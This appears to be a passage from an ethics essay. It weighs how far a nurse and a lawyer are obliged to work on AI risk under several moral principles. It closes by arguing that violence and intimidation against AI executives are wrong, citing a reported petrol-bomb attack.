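She ranks well behind researchers, executives and legislators under the capacity principle, with one possible exception. Suppose her hospital uses an AI system to decide which patients need attention first, and she notices that it keeps underrating one kind of emergency. The system's designers may not know this, reporting it takes little time, and she may be better placed to do so than anyone else.

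If everyone owes an equal sacrifice, she may already have made hers. Under the rule that everyone should spend a tenth of their working time preventing serious harm, she has done her share after the first half-day of each week. Her work still counts even though the hospital pays her for it, since AI companies pay their safety researchers too. Under Collins's duty to signal willingness, she owes only a little more. She could tell her union or a local group that she would help if enough others did, and then turn up when they need her.

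Nearly all these views imply that she should vote carefully, report faults she notices, and occasionally help when it takes little effort. Only Singer's strong principle clearly requires her to give her two hours every week, and those hours might do more good elsewhere. So she seems to have no duty to spend them on AI.

### A lawyer who could move into AI policy

Suppose a lawyer has spent ten years advising companies on government regulation. She is well paid, has a year's savings, and knows how agencies write rules, which technically strong applicants often don't know. She knows little about AI.

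She can't make an organisation hire her either, so any duty she has here is to apply, or to learn enough to be worth hiring. 80,000 Hours asked 38 people running leading organisations how newcomers should build their skills (*Survey results*, 2025). They most often recommended courses from BlueDot, followed by the Talos Fellowship and the MATS programme. An introductory course would take her a few evenings and might show her whether she could contribute.

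Leaving her job would be a much greater sacrifice. Thirteen professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, some of them from law and policy, called the move the most complicated career change they had ever made. At least three people in the wider group gave up secure, well-paid positions while supporting families. Singer's moderate principle doesn't require her to do that. But many lawyers already do some unpaid work for good causes, and she could use hers to work on an AI bill or advise an employee who wants to report a danger. She would probably lose nothing morally significant by doing so.

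Under the strong principle, she ought to move if policy work would prevent more harm than keeping her salary and giving much of it away. Grantmakers already struggle to spend their money well, and wealthy AI employees may soon give them more, so her work may do more good than her donations. But if an employer has 20 other strong candidates, hiring her adds only the difference between her work and the next-best candidate's. She has a much stronger reason to move if a post has been empty for six months because nobody suitable applied.

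Under the capacity principle, the lawyer should be among the first to help when a campaign needs legal drafting. The nurse could spend a year of free evenings drafting a ballot measure and still leave a flaw that would lead a court to strike it down. If the duty is one of equal sacrifice, the lawyer should achieve more per hour than the nurse but needn't give up more. If the lawyer is also helping an AI client escape safety rules, the contribution principle gives her a separate and probably stronger reason to stop that work.

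So she seems to have a duty to find out what she could do, and to do some legal work that fits around her present job. She has no duty to change career unless the move would require fairly little sacrifice and an employer particularly needs her. If both are true, most of these views would require her to move or come close to requiring it, and her lack of technical skill would be a very poor excuse for not moving.

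### Rest, family and other causes

The nurse and the lawyer both have other duties, some of them more pressing than any duty to reduce AI risk. If the nurse gives up sleep for a campaign, she may give a patient the wrong dose. Her children also depend on her in particular, and no one else can replace her as their parent. The lawyer's family may have a say in whether they move to Washington.

Other causes have a claim too, since Singer's principle applies to anything bad that a person could prevent. Someone who spends her free time at a hospice, or gives a tenth of her income to prevent malaria, isn't neglecting a duty to work on AI. She may reasonably prefer a cause where she can be fairly sure of helping, since estimates of what any one person can do about AI vary widely. But someone who gives nothing to other causes can't use them as a reason to do nothing about AI.

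### Violence and intimidation

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a manifesto listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Transformer reports that he had posted on the public forum of PauseAI, a campaign group, and that the group condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

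A person who could prevent a harm only by doing something seriously wrong has no duty to prevent it, even if everyone's life is at stake and lawful methods have failed. Those circumstances don't make everything that could work permissible. Singer's principle makes an exception when prevention would mean doing something wrong in itself. Someone who really had no permissible way to help would have no duty to help, and their lack of influence would be a reason to stop blaming themselves.

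A more serious argument for violence appeals to the defence of others. Most people think a bystander may use force to stop a murderer only if the murder is imminent, the force is likely to stop it and nothing milder would. An attack on an AI executive meets none of these conditions. Informed people disagree about whether a catastrophe is coming, a company that lost its chief executive would appoint another, and by the end of the year voters in dozens of towns had restricted the industry peacefully. Violence would also make it easier to dismiss everyone who worries about AI as an extremist. Transformer suggests that political organising gives angry people a better outlet, and notes that decades of climate campaigning have not led to the violence one might have feared. That is plausible, although a comparison with one movement can't settle it.

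People can put pressure on politicians and companies without intimidating anyone. Piqua's voters removed their commissioners from office, and customers can refuse to buy from a company they distrust. No politician or company has a right to people's continued support. Peaceful law-breaking, such as blocking an entrance, is harder to judge, but protesters can do it without threatening anyone. Publishing an engineer's home address is intimidation because it makes her afraid for her own safety and her family's, and it is wrong even if nobody goes there. It may also make other engineers less willing to put their names to a warning.
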